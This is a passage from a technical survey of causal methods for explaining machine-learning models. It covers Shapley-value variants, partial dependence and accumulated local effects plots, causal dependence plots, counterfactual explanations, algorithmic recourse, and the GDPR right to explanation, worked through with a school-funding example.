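The values on the two arrows that enter the prediction are the marginal scores, −0.375 and 0.875. The values on the two arrows that leave income add up to 0.5, which is income's asymmetric score. In this example, the marginal and asymmetric scores are sums over different sets of arrows in the same graph.

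Wang and colleagues tested the method on census data by explaining a prediction of whether a person earned more than $50,000. Marginal, conditional and asymmetric scores made age seem unimportant, but *Shapley Flow* showed that it had opposite effects along different arrows in the causal graph. However, the method gives readers more numbers to take in, and the user must supply the graph. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, add that the method assumes no unobserved confounders.

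### When the assumed graph is wrong

Asymmetric and causal Shapley values don't require a complete causal graph. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for R and Python, the user of either method sorts the features into groups and states which groups affect which others. For causal Shapley values, the user also states whether the features within a group vary together because of a common cause or because they influence each other.

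These statements can change the scores a great deal. The table applies different assumptions to the same model, the same data and the same family:

| Assumption | Causal: P | Causal: F | Asymmetric: P | Asymmetric: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income determines funding | 0.0625 | 0.4375 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Funding determines income | −0.1875 | 0.6875 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A common cause determines both | −0.375 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
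| They influence each other | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Income's causal score even changes sign. The scores in every row add up to 0.5, so checking the total will not reveal a mistake. Switching between a common cause and mutual influence changes income's causal score by 0.625, more than reversing the arrow does. Asymmetric scores are the same in both cases.

Asymmetric scores can also change sharply when the user adds an arrow between features that don't influence each other. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, where the inputs are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.5. When the output is 1, each input scores 0.25. If the user declares that X₁ comes before X₂, the asymmetric scores become 0 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂, even if X₁ has no influence on X₂. The causal scores stay at 0.25. Heskes and colleagues accept that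 asymmetric scores may be preferable when there is a clear order in time, but they consider symmetric scores much less sensitive to errors in the graph.

Even with the right graph, the user has to estimate how the features depend on one another. Heskes and colleagues assume a multivariate normal distribution, which would be a poor fit for a feature with only two values, like income in the school example. Other researchers start from a complete SCM. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) allows the SCM to come from experts or a causal discovery algorithm, but any mistakes in the SCM will carry over into the scores. If several graphs are plausible, it is safer to calculate the scores under each and report the range.

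### Learning effects from synthetic worlds

Flaxman and colleagues do not ask the user for a graph. Their system, FADO, which estimates effects on the real outcome, is a prior-fitted network, a neural network that learns from a large number of synthetic datasets how to analyse a new one. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random SCM from one of 11 families and generate a table of data from it.
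2. Use the SCM to calculate the effect of intervening on each feature.
3. Adjust the network so that it predicts these effects better from the table alone.

After 150,000 rounds, the network can take a real table and output an estimated effect for every feature in one pass.

Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on 200 new SCMs from each family, with five features and 512 rows of data per SCM. For linear SCMs, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.95, against 0.62 for a baseline that doubles each feature's correlation with the outcome. For one family with hidden confounders, it was 0.74, against 0.60 for the baseline. In that family, estimates for features with no effect were off by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.02 in the linear family. These results are good, but they may not carry over to real data, because the test SCMs came from the same families as the training SCMs.

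FADO still depends on causal assumptions, which are now made in choosing the synthetic worlds. Flaxman and colleagues prove that when several SCMs fit a table, the best output under their training objective is the average of the effects, weighted by each SCM's probability. Suppose we know the salary equation in the school example but consider it equally likely that income determines funding and that funding determines income. On FADO's scale, the effect of income on salary is 2 in one case and −1.5 in the other. The average is 0.25, so a user who sees only that number could infer a small positive effect, although the effect is large in both cases.

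### Counterfactual scores and an impossibility theorem

Causal Shapley values use the observed features of a case but average over people who may respond differently from the person in question. Lee and colleagues, from Columbia University's Causal AI Lab, propose counterfactual Shapley values to correct this. The method first infers the case's noise from everything known about the case, including its outcome. It then replaces some of the case's features with those of a randomly drawn case, lets the other variables respond, and averages the resulting changes over all orders of the features. In the school example without noise, there is nothing to infer, so the scores are again 0.0625 and 0.4375.

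Their example of Alice, who gets a flu shot but still catches the flu, shows the difference. The shot reduces the risk of flu from 91% to 1% and never causes it, and 10% of people get the shot. The shot's interventional Shapley value is −0.81, because a 1% risk is 81 percentage points below the overall rate of 82%. But since the shot never causes flu, Alice would also have caught it without the shot, so the shot's counterfactual score is 0.

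Lee and colleagues also trained two classifiers on coloured digits, one on the colour images and one on greyscale copies, so that only one of them could use hue. Conditional scores were identical for the two classifiers. Interventional scores differed, but gave hue some credit even for zeros, which were white in this dataset and so had no hue to change. The counterfactual method produced ranges rather than exact scores, and the ranges for zeros correctly included a score of 0. The researchers designed the dataset to expose this problem, so the test does not show how often it matters in practice. The publication page of Bareinboim, who directs the lab, still lists the work as a technical report. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, have since applied the idea to reinforcement learning, to separate an agent's skill from its luck.

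Counterfactual scores require more causal knowledge than any of the other scores. Lee and colleagues prove for binary variables that, without causal assumptions, even knowing exactly how often every combination of features and outcome occurs gives no information about any counterfactual Shapley value. They call this an explanatory impossibility theorem. They prove it by constructing two SCMs that both reproduce the data, one with the largest possible relevant effects and one with the smallest.

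The data give some information about the score, so "no information" is slightly too strong. Suppose there is a single feature, and both the feature and the outcome are 1 in the case being explained. By Lee and colleagues' own formula, the score is the share of all cases in which the feature is 0, multiplied by the probability that this case's outcome would have been 0 without the feature. We can calculate that share from the data, and if it is one half, the score must lie between 0 and 0.5. Narrowing the range further requires experiments or causal assumptions, however many cases we collect.

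## Plots of how predictions respond to one input

A feature score is a single number, so it can't show whether a prediction rises steadily with income, levels off or turns down. A response plot can, because it plots the model's prediction against the feature. To draw the curve, someone must choose values for the other features at each point. In the school example, this choice determines whether the curve for parental income slopes up or down.

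### Partial dependence plots

Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot (PDP) in a 2001 paper that now has, according to a talk by Loftus, more than 26,000 citations. The procedure needs a dataset of n cases and a grid of values for the plotted feature j. At each grid value x, a program overwrites feature j with x in every case, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's predictions:

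PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

Here xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for all the features of case i except j.

If we set every family's income to 0.5, the predictions are 0 and 1.75, which average 0.875. If we set it to 1, they are −0.75 and 1, which average 0.125. The PDP for income therefore falls by 0.75. The PDP for funding rises by 1.75, from −0.375 to 1.375.

If the model is a sum of one term for the plotted feature and another for everything else, Friedman's averaging gives a PDP with exactly the shape of the first term. The model f = F − P² is such a sum, so its PDP for income has the shape of −P².

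Half of these predictions are for families that never occur, which is the weakness of the PDP. For instance, the prediction of −0.75 is for a rich family (P = 1) whose school has funding of only 0.25. The model g = 2P − 1 makes the same predictions as f for every real family, but its PDP for income rises by 1. So the two PDPs slope in opposite directions only because the models make different predictions for families that never occur.

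### One curve for each case

A PDP shows an average, so it can also hide differences between cases. If a feature raises the prediction for half of the cases and lowers it for the other half, the PDP may be flat. *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)* describes a possible clinical example, a model that predicts whether a patient will have surgery to lengthen the calf muscles. A stiff ankle may be a stronger reason to operate at some ages than at others, but a PDP for ankle motion averages over all ages.

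In 2015 Goldstein and colleagues proposed plotting the curves separately, as individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The curve for case i is f(x, xᵢ,₋ⱼ), and the PDP is the average of all the curves. In the school example, the poorer family's curve goes from 0 to −0.75 and the richer family's from 1.75 to 1. The curves are parallel because income and funding do not interact in f. Curves that cross or fan out would show an interaction. ICE curves use the same altered inputs as the PDP, so they still include impossible families.

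### Accumulated local effects

An M-plot avoids impossible families by averaging only over cases that really have the plotted value. But like conditional Shapley values, it can wrongly give credit to a feature that the model ignores. For the model (F − 0.25)/1.75, which uses only funding, the M-plot for income would rise by 1.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, designed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots to avoid both problems. (A journal version with Jingyu Zhu followed in 2020.) An ALE plot adds up many small changes:

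1. Cut the range of the feature into intervals with boundaries q₀ < q₁ < … < q_L. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, uses 20 intervals based on quantiles, so that each contains about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the upper boundary and again at the lower boundary, keeping the other features as they are.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
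4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

In symbols, for a value x in interval m, with n_l cases in interval l:

ALEⱼ(x) = Σ_{l ≤ m} (1/n_l) Σ_{i in l} [f(q_l, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − f(q_{l−1}, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)] − constant

Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, and funding is still exactly 2P³. A family with an income of 0.95 has funding of 1.71. For the interval from 0.9 to 1, the program combines this funding with incomes of 0.9 and 1. Real families with those incomes have funding of 1.46 and 2, so the altered inputs are close to real ones. The prediction changes by −0.19. Adding up the changes between incomes of 0.5 and 1 gives −0.75, the same as the PDP, but the program never combines an income of 1 with funding of 0.25.

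ALE plots also need fewer runs of the model. For 1,000 cases and a grid of 20 values, a PDP takes 20,000 runs, whereas an ALE plot takes 2,000, because each case is run only at the two ends of the interval it belongs to.

ALE plots avoid extrapolation only if the features vary at least slightly independently of each other, although Apley states that they do not require it. In the noise-free example, the model 2P³ − P² agrees with f on every real family, yet its ALE plot rises by 1 between 0.5 and 1 while that of f falls by 0.75. The plots differ because even very narrow intervals require predictions slightly away from the real data, where the two models disagree. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, add that an ALE plot is valid only locally, within each interval. Different families contribute to different parts of the curve, so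 a long stretch may not describe how the prediction for any one family would change.

### Using impossible cases to hide discrimination

In its guidelines, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects insurers that set prices with tree-based models to submit plots of how each variable relates to the predicted outcome. An insurer with something to hide could make a PDP misleading by changing the model's predictions for impossible cases, which affect the plot but hardly any customer.

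Xin and colleagues show that this is a practical problem by altering models so that their PDPs became nearly flat while almost all predictions for real cases stayed the same. They did this for the driver's age and the vehicle's value in a dataset of about 100,000 French car insurance records, and for age and race in the COMPAS dataset, which records whether 5,855 people screened in Florida in 2013 and 2014 reoffended within two years. The original COMPAS plot showed a lower predicted risk for older people, but the altered one suggested that age made hardly any difference.

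The manipulation works only if the plotted feature is related to the others, since otherwise there are no impossible combinations to use. But the relationship can be weak. In a simulation where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.3, the altered model kept about 92% of the original predictions. Making the plot match the desired shape more closely generally means changing more real predictions. Xin and colleagues assume that the regulator can't inspect the model's code.

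Plotting all the ICE curves helps reveal manipulation. On the COMPAS data, the full set of curves looked abnormal after the manipulation, but the curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed far less, so a summary of the curves is not enough. Xin and colleagues advise against using PDPs to prove that a model doesn't discriminate. This seems right, at least when the company that draws the plot has an interest in the result.

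### When a PDP shows a real effect

An honest PDP describes a model's predictions, but people often want to know about the real outcome. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from a coincidence. Friedman's formula is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment formula, which estimates the effect of X on an outcome Y from observational data:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

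Z is a set of other variables. If we take Z to be all the remaining features and use the model's prediction as the estimate of E[Y | X = x, Z = z], the right-hand side is the PDP. A PDP therefore estimates the real effect of X on Y if the model predicts well and Z satisfies the back-door criterion, which has two conditions:

- Z contains nothing that X affects, directly or indirectly.
- Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y. A back-door path is a route through the causal graph, following arrows in either direction, that starts with an arrow pointing into X.

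The simplest back-door path runs through a confounder, as in X ← A → Y, and including A in Z blocks it. Including B also blocks a chain such as A → B → Y. A variable with two arrows of the path pointing into it, such as B in A → B ← C, blocks the path unless Z includes that variable or anything it affects.

In the school example, the criterion holds for funding, so the PDP's rise of 1.75 is the real effect. It fails for income because the other feature, funding, is a mediator.

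Adding a variable to Z can introduce bias. Suppose B affects both X and Y, so Z must include B. Suppose also that A affects both B and X, and that C affects both B and Y. Among cases with the same value of B, A and C become related, which opens the path X ← A → B ← C → Y. Z must then include A or C as well. A PDP always adjusts for all the remaining features, which developers usually choose for predictive accuracy rather than for causal adjustment. If the causal graph is known, an analyst can choose a suitable adjustment set instead. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* covers this approach for both PDPs and ALE plots.

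Zhao and Hastie apply their causal reading of the PDP to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution affects none of the other features, and that those features block every back-door path. With three machine-learning methods, the PDP suggests that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. All the ICE curves drop at about the same concentration. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or whether some confounding remains.

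In the same data, prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but the ICE curves mostly fall. Buyers seem willing to pay more to live close to the centre if everything else is equal, but central districts have other disadvantages, perhaps more crime, that lower prices. The total and direct effects of distance have opposite signs, like those of income in the school example.

The quality of the model also matters. For a dataset on the fuel economy of 398 cars, the three methods disagreed about the direction of the effect of acceleration. Zhao and Hastie say that the causal assumptions in all these examples are only their own judgement. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) points out that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion. Zhao and Hastie therefore use PDPs to suggest causal hypotheses, which a more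 careful study should then test.

### Letting the other features respond

Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, gives an example where no amount of data on the features would help. Let X₁ and X₂ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the model output X₂. The PDP for X₁ is correctly flat, because the model ignores X₁. But suppose X₂ is generated by multiplying X₁ by another random sign. Changing X₁ in the world would then reverse the prediction in every case, even though X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated.

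In the talk, Loftus distinguishes what a model does with a feature from how the model depends on that feature. A PDP shows the first. To show the second, Loftus and colleagues developed causal dependence plots, which use an explicit causal model to determine how the other features respond when the plotted feature changes. This explanatory causal model is a structural causal model of the features, with the prediction added as a variable whose equation is f. It needs to include only the plotted feature and the features it affects, not the real outcome.

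The algorithm uses the three steps for counterfactuals: abduction, action and prediction. For every case in a dataset and every value on the grid, it sets the plotted feature to that value, recalculates everything the feature affects while keeping the case's noise the same, and records the black box's prediction. The plot shows one curve for each case and the average of the curves. For the family in the earlier counterfactual example, whose school had funding of 0.45, the curve reaches 1.2 at an income of 1. A PDP would leave the funding at 0.45, giving a prediction of −0.55.

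### Total, direct and indirect dependence

The same causal model can produce several plots, depending on which features may respond:

- A total dependence plot lets everything respond.
- A natural direct dependence plot changes the feature but resets everything it affects to the observed values.
- A natural indirect dependence plot does the reverse. The affected features respond, but the black box still receives the observed value of the plotted feature.
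- A partially controlled dependence plot fixes some other feature at a chosen value for everyone.

For parental income, the average curves are:

| Plot | Income 0.5 | Income 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Natural direct | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.75 |
| Natural indirect | −0.375 | 1.375 | +1.75 |
| Controlled, with funding of 1 for every school | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |

The direct and indirect changes add up to the total here because income and funding do not interact in f. In general they need not. (Anyone who implements the indirect plot should follow Loftus and colleagues' definition. Their printed pseudocode gives the black box the new income instead of the observed one, which would produce the total dependence again.)

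The natural direct row is identical to the PDP, and Loftus and colleagues prove that it always is. Setting the plotted feature may change the features it affects, but the natural direct plot resets those to their observed values, and the other features never change. The black box therefore receives the same input as for an ICE curve, and the average of these curves is the PDP. Loftus and colleagues believe this is the first causal interpretation of PDPs that is valid for every causal model, though they credit Cox with noticing the connection in 2018.

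The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it makes clear what a PDP measures. The theorem concerns the prediction, whereas Zhao and Hastie's result concerns the real outcome and needs the back-door criterion. Zhao interprets ALE plots similarly, as natural direct effects accumulated over small steps, with the extra assumption that the plotted feature and the features it affects have no common cause.

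Even if we interpret the PDP causally, calculating the direct effect of income still requires predictions for impossible families, such as a rich family with a poorly funded school. The total dependence plot avoids such families if the causal model is right, but it rises by 1 for both f and g, so we can't tell from it whether a model uses funding. Someone who wants to know both how a model uses income and what would happen if incomes changed needs both plots.

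### The salary simulation and the protein data

In their main simulation, Loftus and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on the noisy version of the school example. The linear model's total dependence on income is a curve because funding rises with the cube of income. For the random forest, the PDP suggests that income matters little, especially below an income of 1, while the total dependence plot rises much more clearly.

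ALE and SHAP plots of the forest looked much like the PDP because all three leave out the effect of income that passes through funding. An analyst who compared them might wrongly conclude from their agreement that income hardly matters.

Loftus and colleagues tested the plots on real measurements of proteins and other signalling molecules in human cells. They trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein, p44/42, from the others, and took the causal model from a published graph of how the molecules affect each other. As the level of the protein PKA rises, the predicted level of p44/42 falls overall in the PDP, ALE and SHAP plots but rises in the total dependence plot. So the choice of plot can reverse a conclusion even with real data. The result does not establish what PKA does in a cell, which Loftus and colleagues say was not their focus.

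### When the causal model is uncertain or wrong

If several causal models are plausible, the plot can show a band that covers the curves from all of them. Loftus and colleagues do this for the salary example by adding a second candidate model in which income does not affect funding. In the two-family version, raising income from 0.5 to 1 raises the total dependence by 1 under the original model and lowers it by 0.75 under the alternative, so the band includes both a rise and a fall. On the same data, the direct curve is the same under both models, as the theorem implies. The band covers only the models that someone thought to include, so it is not a confidence interval.

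They also tried this on the breast cancer data, where the PC algorithm had left the direction between cell size and cell shape open. They drew the plots for a random forest with an arrow from shape to size, with the reverse arrow, and with no arrow. The apparent influence of cell shape on the predicted diagnosis changed with the choice, particularly in the total dependence plot. (An undirected link in the algorithm's output normally means that one of the two arrows exists, so the version without an arrow is an additional check.)

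Another simulation shows how badly a wrong causal model can mislead. A feature X affects two mediators, M₁ = ½X³ + noise and M₂ = ¼X³ + noise, and the outcome is M₁² + M₂² − ½X² + noise. Loftus and colleagues gave a black box the correct form of the outcome equation, then drew plots for the same black box under the correct causal model and under one in which M₁ affects X instead of the reverse. The formulas imply that moving X from 0 to 2 raises the average prediction by 18 under the correct model. Under the wrong one, M₁ no longer responds to X, and the rise is only 2 if the equation for M₂ stays the same.

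Any plot of a model's predictions will also misrepresent the process that produced the data if the model itself does. When Loftus and colleagues replaced the black box with a linear regression, the plots described the regression correctly but not that process.

### What an auditor can do with them

Causal dependence plots are especially useful for finding indirect discrimination. Suppose a company removes parental income from its model and predicts salaries from school funding alone, using (F − 0.25)/1.75. A PDP for income would be flat, since the model no longer receives income. But the prediction still rises by 1 when income goes from 0.5 to 1, because higher income raises school funding. A total dependence plot can show this kind of effect for any variable in the causal model, even one that the black box never receives. If the law permits differences along some causal paths but not others,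 an auditor can also hold certain features fixed.

The auditor needs only query access to the black box and can supply the causal model herself. Loftus and colleagues point out that a company may care only about accuracy and have no reason to study causes, while a regulator may know more about those causes or have a legal duty to make certain assumptions. A company that could choose its own causal model might also pick the one that gives the most flattering curve. The manipulation by Xin and colleagues should be less effective against total dependence plots, which rely less on impossible cases if the causal model is right, but Loftus and colleagues did not test this.

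If the causal model includes the real outcome, an auditor can plot the model's errors in the same way. For g, the errors on real families are all zero, so an ordinary plot of errors shows no fault. But if every school received funding of 0.25, salaries would average −0.375, and if every school received 2, they would average 1.375, while g would predict 0.5 on average in both cases. The average error, salary minus prediction, goes from −0.875 to +0.875 as funding rises. Loftus and colleagues found the same kind of fault in their random forest, whose errors showed a trend with income and funding under interventions but not in ordinary plots.

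## Counterfactual explanations and advice on changing a decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. This is more useful than a plot of predictions against income to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would have to be different for her to be accepted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000.

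Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a different one. They do not require an account of the model's internal logic, so a company can explain its decisions without publishing its model. Companies care about this because they want to protect trade secrets and stop people from gaming the system.

### Finding the nearest change

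Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed as an optimisation problem:

minimise dist(x′, x) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ ∈ P

Here x is the applicant's data, h is the model's decision, and x′ is the altered data. The function dist measures how different x′ is from x. P is an optional set of plausible inputs, which might exclude people unlike anyone in the dataset.

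There are several ways to search for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues use gradients to move the input step by step towards a different decision. Another method samples points in growing spheres around the original input until it finds one that gets a different decision. Genetic algorithms need only the model's outputs. Satisfiability solvers, which check logical conditions, can guarantee how close their answer is to the nearest counterfactual.

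### Why there are many answers

Karimi and colleagues use a lender that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000

The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, which give her a score of 200,000, 25,000 below the threshold for the loan. She would get the loan if her salary were $100,000 or her balance were $30,000, with the other unchanged. Many combinations of smaller increases in both would also be enough.

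Which of these is nearest depends on the distance function. Karimi and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's range in the data and add up the results. Their figures imply that salaries range about four times as widely as balances, so $1,000 of balance counts as much as $4,000 of salary. The $5,000 rise in balance therefore counts as much as a $20,000 rise in salary, which is less than the $25,000 rise needed, so it is the nearest counterfactual. With straight-line distance on the same scale, the nearest would be a rise of about $9,800 in salary and $3,050 in balance. Adding up the changes tends to favour counterfactuals that alter only a few features, while straight-line distance spreads the change over all of them.

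The nearest change may also be useless to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues point out that it matters whether a person can change a variable at all and how likely the change is in reality, so several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one. Later methods therefore look for more than a short distance:

- Sparsity means changing few features. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) treats it as a way to make the explanation easier to understand.
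- Plausibility means that the altered case could realistically exist.
- Feasibility means that the person could bring the change about, which rules out becoming younger.
- Diversity means offering several different routes to the same decision.

A counterfactual can be plausible without being feasible. Raising the applicant's credit score is a plausible change because many people who resemble her have a higher score. It isn't feasible as advice, though, because she can't set her score directly.

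### DiCE

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for k counterfactuals at once. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives its objective, which is to minimise

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, c_k)

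The first term penalises counterfactuals cᵢ whose predictions are far from the desired outcome y. The second penalises distance from the original case, and the third rewards differences between the counterfactuals. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of these aims. Because missing the desired outcome is only penalised, some counterfactuals may not change the decision, so each one is worth checking.

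The diversity term comes from determinantal point processes, a tool for choosing varied sets. It is the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the loan example, a high λ₂ would favour a pair of routes, one through salary and one through savings, over a pair that differs by a few dollars.

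Mothilal and colleagues report that on four real datasets DiCE produced more diverse sets of counterfactuals than earlier methods, and that these sets approximated the model's decision boundary well near the case being explained. They also proposed the metrics used in this comparison. A diverse set is not necessarily one that people can act on.

### The difference from Pearl's counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of what score the model would have returned if some variables had been different and the rest had stayed the same. They compare it to explaining a belief. If a man trusts a woman only because she is a Capricorn, then saying that he wouldn't trust her if she weren't a Capricorn truthfully explains his belief, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. A counterfactual explanation therefore requires no knowledge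 of causes in the world.

A counterfactual in Pearl's sense changes a fact and lets everything that depends on it respond, through abduction, action and prediction. The school example shows that this can contradict a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a lender gives student loans if the predicted salary f = F − P² is at least 0.2, where F is funding and P is parental income. For the poorer family, with P = 0.5 and F = 0.25, the prediction is 0. Lowering parental income to about 0.22 and leaving funding alone raises the prediction to 0.2, so "with poorer parents, you would have got the loan" is a correct counterfactual explanation. But if the parents really earned that little, funding would fall to about 0.02 and the prediction to about −0.03, so the student would still not get the loan.

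The explanation correctly describes how different answers on the student's form would change the decision, but it is wrong about the effects of making those changes in her life. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling such explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual".

Wachter and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. They suggest calculating a change in income together with a change in career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation. This helps, but someone still has to know which changes go together.

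### From a different input to an action

Recourse is an action a person could take to get a different decision from a model. According to Karimi and colleagues, methods that derive recourse directly from a counterfactual explanation assume that the person can change the listed features without affecting any others, and that a counterfactual closer to the person's current features takes less effort to reach.

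Neither holds if people save part of their salary. In their example, balance = 0.3 × salary + a personal amount, which is $2,500 for this applicant. Each extra dollar of salary then adds 1 to her total directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through her savings. She needs 25,000 more, so a raise of 25,000/2.5 = $10,000 is enough. Her salary becomes $85,000 and her balance $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly 225,000. (The paper calls this a rise of 14%, but it is 13.3%.)

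On the scale used above, this new position is 22,000 from her present one, while the $5,000 rise in balance counts as 20,000. But she only has to get the raise, which counts as 10,000. So a search for the nearest input would reject the raise, even though it takes half the effort.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of inputs. Their method, recourse through minimal interventions, finds the least demanding action that changes the decision once the other features have responded. They prove that acting only on the features a counterfactual explanation changes is guaranteed in general to produce the input it describes only if those features affect no others. Advice that ignores causes can be too demanding, and it can also fail. In their example, a model suggests that a team of rice growers plant at a higher altitude. If every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature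 by 1 °C, the predicted yield may not improve.

The causal model also changes which features count as fixed. A person can't set her credit score directly, but it may rise if she saves more. A method that holds the score constant misses this effect. Karimi and colleagues divide features into those that can't change (such as race), those that change only as a result of other features changing (such as the credit score), and those that people can act on directly (such as the balance).

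The way an action changes a feature also matters. Suppose the applicant gets a $5,000 raise and some money from her family. The raise adds $1,500 to her savings, so she needs another $2,500 to reach the required balance of $29,000. An ordinary intervention, do(balance = 29,000), would cut the link between salary and savings, as if she stopped saving from her raise, and would count the whole $4,000 increase as her effort. Karimi and colleagues therefore also allow additive interventions, which add to a feature and leave its usual causes in place.

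They tried the method on a German credit dataset. One applicant whom the model classified as risky was a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. The conventional method's advice was to wait six years, until he was 38. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which in their causal model also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. For 50 rejected applicants, the conventional advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal advice when the credit model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

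This result could not have gone the other way, because Karimi and colleagues prove that their method can't do worse than a feasible conventional recommendation that works, provided the causal model is right, and they calculated the costs in the same causal model they had used to find the advice. They also chose how to weigh a year of waiting against a smaller loan, and an applicant might weigh these differently. The experiment shows how large the savings can be under these assumptions, but it didn't test whether the advice works when people follow it.

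### When the causal model is unknown

Few lenders know how much of a raise their applicants would save. If the balance changes by r for each extra dollar of salary, the applicant needs a raise of 25,000/(1 + 5r):

| Change in balance per extra dollar of salary | Salary needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | $85,000 |
| 0.1 | about $91,700 |
| 0 | $100,000 |
| −0.1 | $125,000 |
| −0.2 or lower | no raise is enough |

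The balance might fall if, for example, the better job is in a more expensive city. If the true figure is 0.1, an applicant who follows the causal advice and reaches $85,000 will fail again, with a total of 215,000. The advice could also be wrong if there are hidden common causes or if the equations change between the decision and the action, since Karimi and colleagues assume neither happens.

One reply is that leaving out the causal model doesn't avoid the problem, because the conventional advice of $100,000 is correct only if r is 0. That is also a causal assumption, and usually a less realistic one. The advice isn't reliably cautious either, because it fails for any negative r.

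It is better to admit the uncertainty, as *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) does by taking a probabilistic approach. If half of all applicants save 0.3 of a raise and half save 0.1, advising a salary of $85,000 works for half of them, and advising $91,700 works for all. The lender can tell applicants how likely each option is to succeed, and they can decide whether the added certainty is worth the extra effort. This still requires a reasonable estimate of r, the share of a raise that applicants save, and data on different people's salaries and balances may not provide one.

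### When the model changes, or only the prediction does

Savings take time to build up, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues base their advice only on the current model. If the lender later raises its threshold to 230,000, the applicant who has reached $85,000 will need $87,000 instead. A method can allow for this by aiming beyond the threshold, but it then demands more from every applicant. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, cites several that try to find advice that stays valid when the model changes. The lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

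Changing a prediction also doesn't necessarily improve the real outcome. The applicant could borrow $5,000 from a relative and put it in her account on the day she applies. The model would approve the loan, but she would be no more likely to repay it, and perhaps less likely, since she would have another debt.

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) considers this problem together with changes to the model, and the two are connected. If many applicants borrow money to raise their balances, a high balance will become a weaker sign that someone will repay. A lender that retrains its model on these cases will give the balance less weight, so the advice will stop working. Advice that improves people's ability to repay is less likely to fail for this reason.

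It therefore makes sense to recommend only actions that improve the real outcome, if someone knows which ones do. But this is a poor rule for explanations. A regulator would want to know that a borrowed $5,000 is enough to get a loan, because it reveals a weakness in the model. An applicant who needs the loan might also reasonably object if the lender withheld the easiest way to get it.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

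The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. For these decisions, Article 15(1)(h) gives the person affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since taken a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

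The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency also told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. One Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score, and another asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

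The Court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula, but the Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficient explanation. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. If it believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

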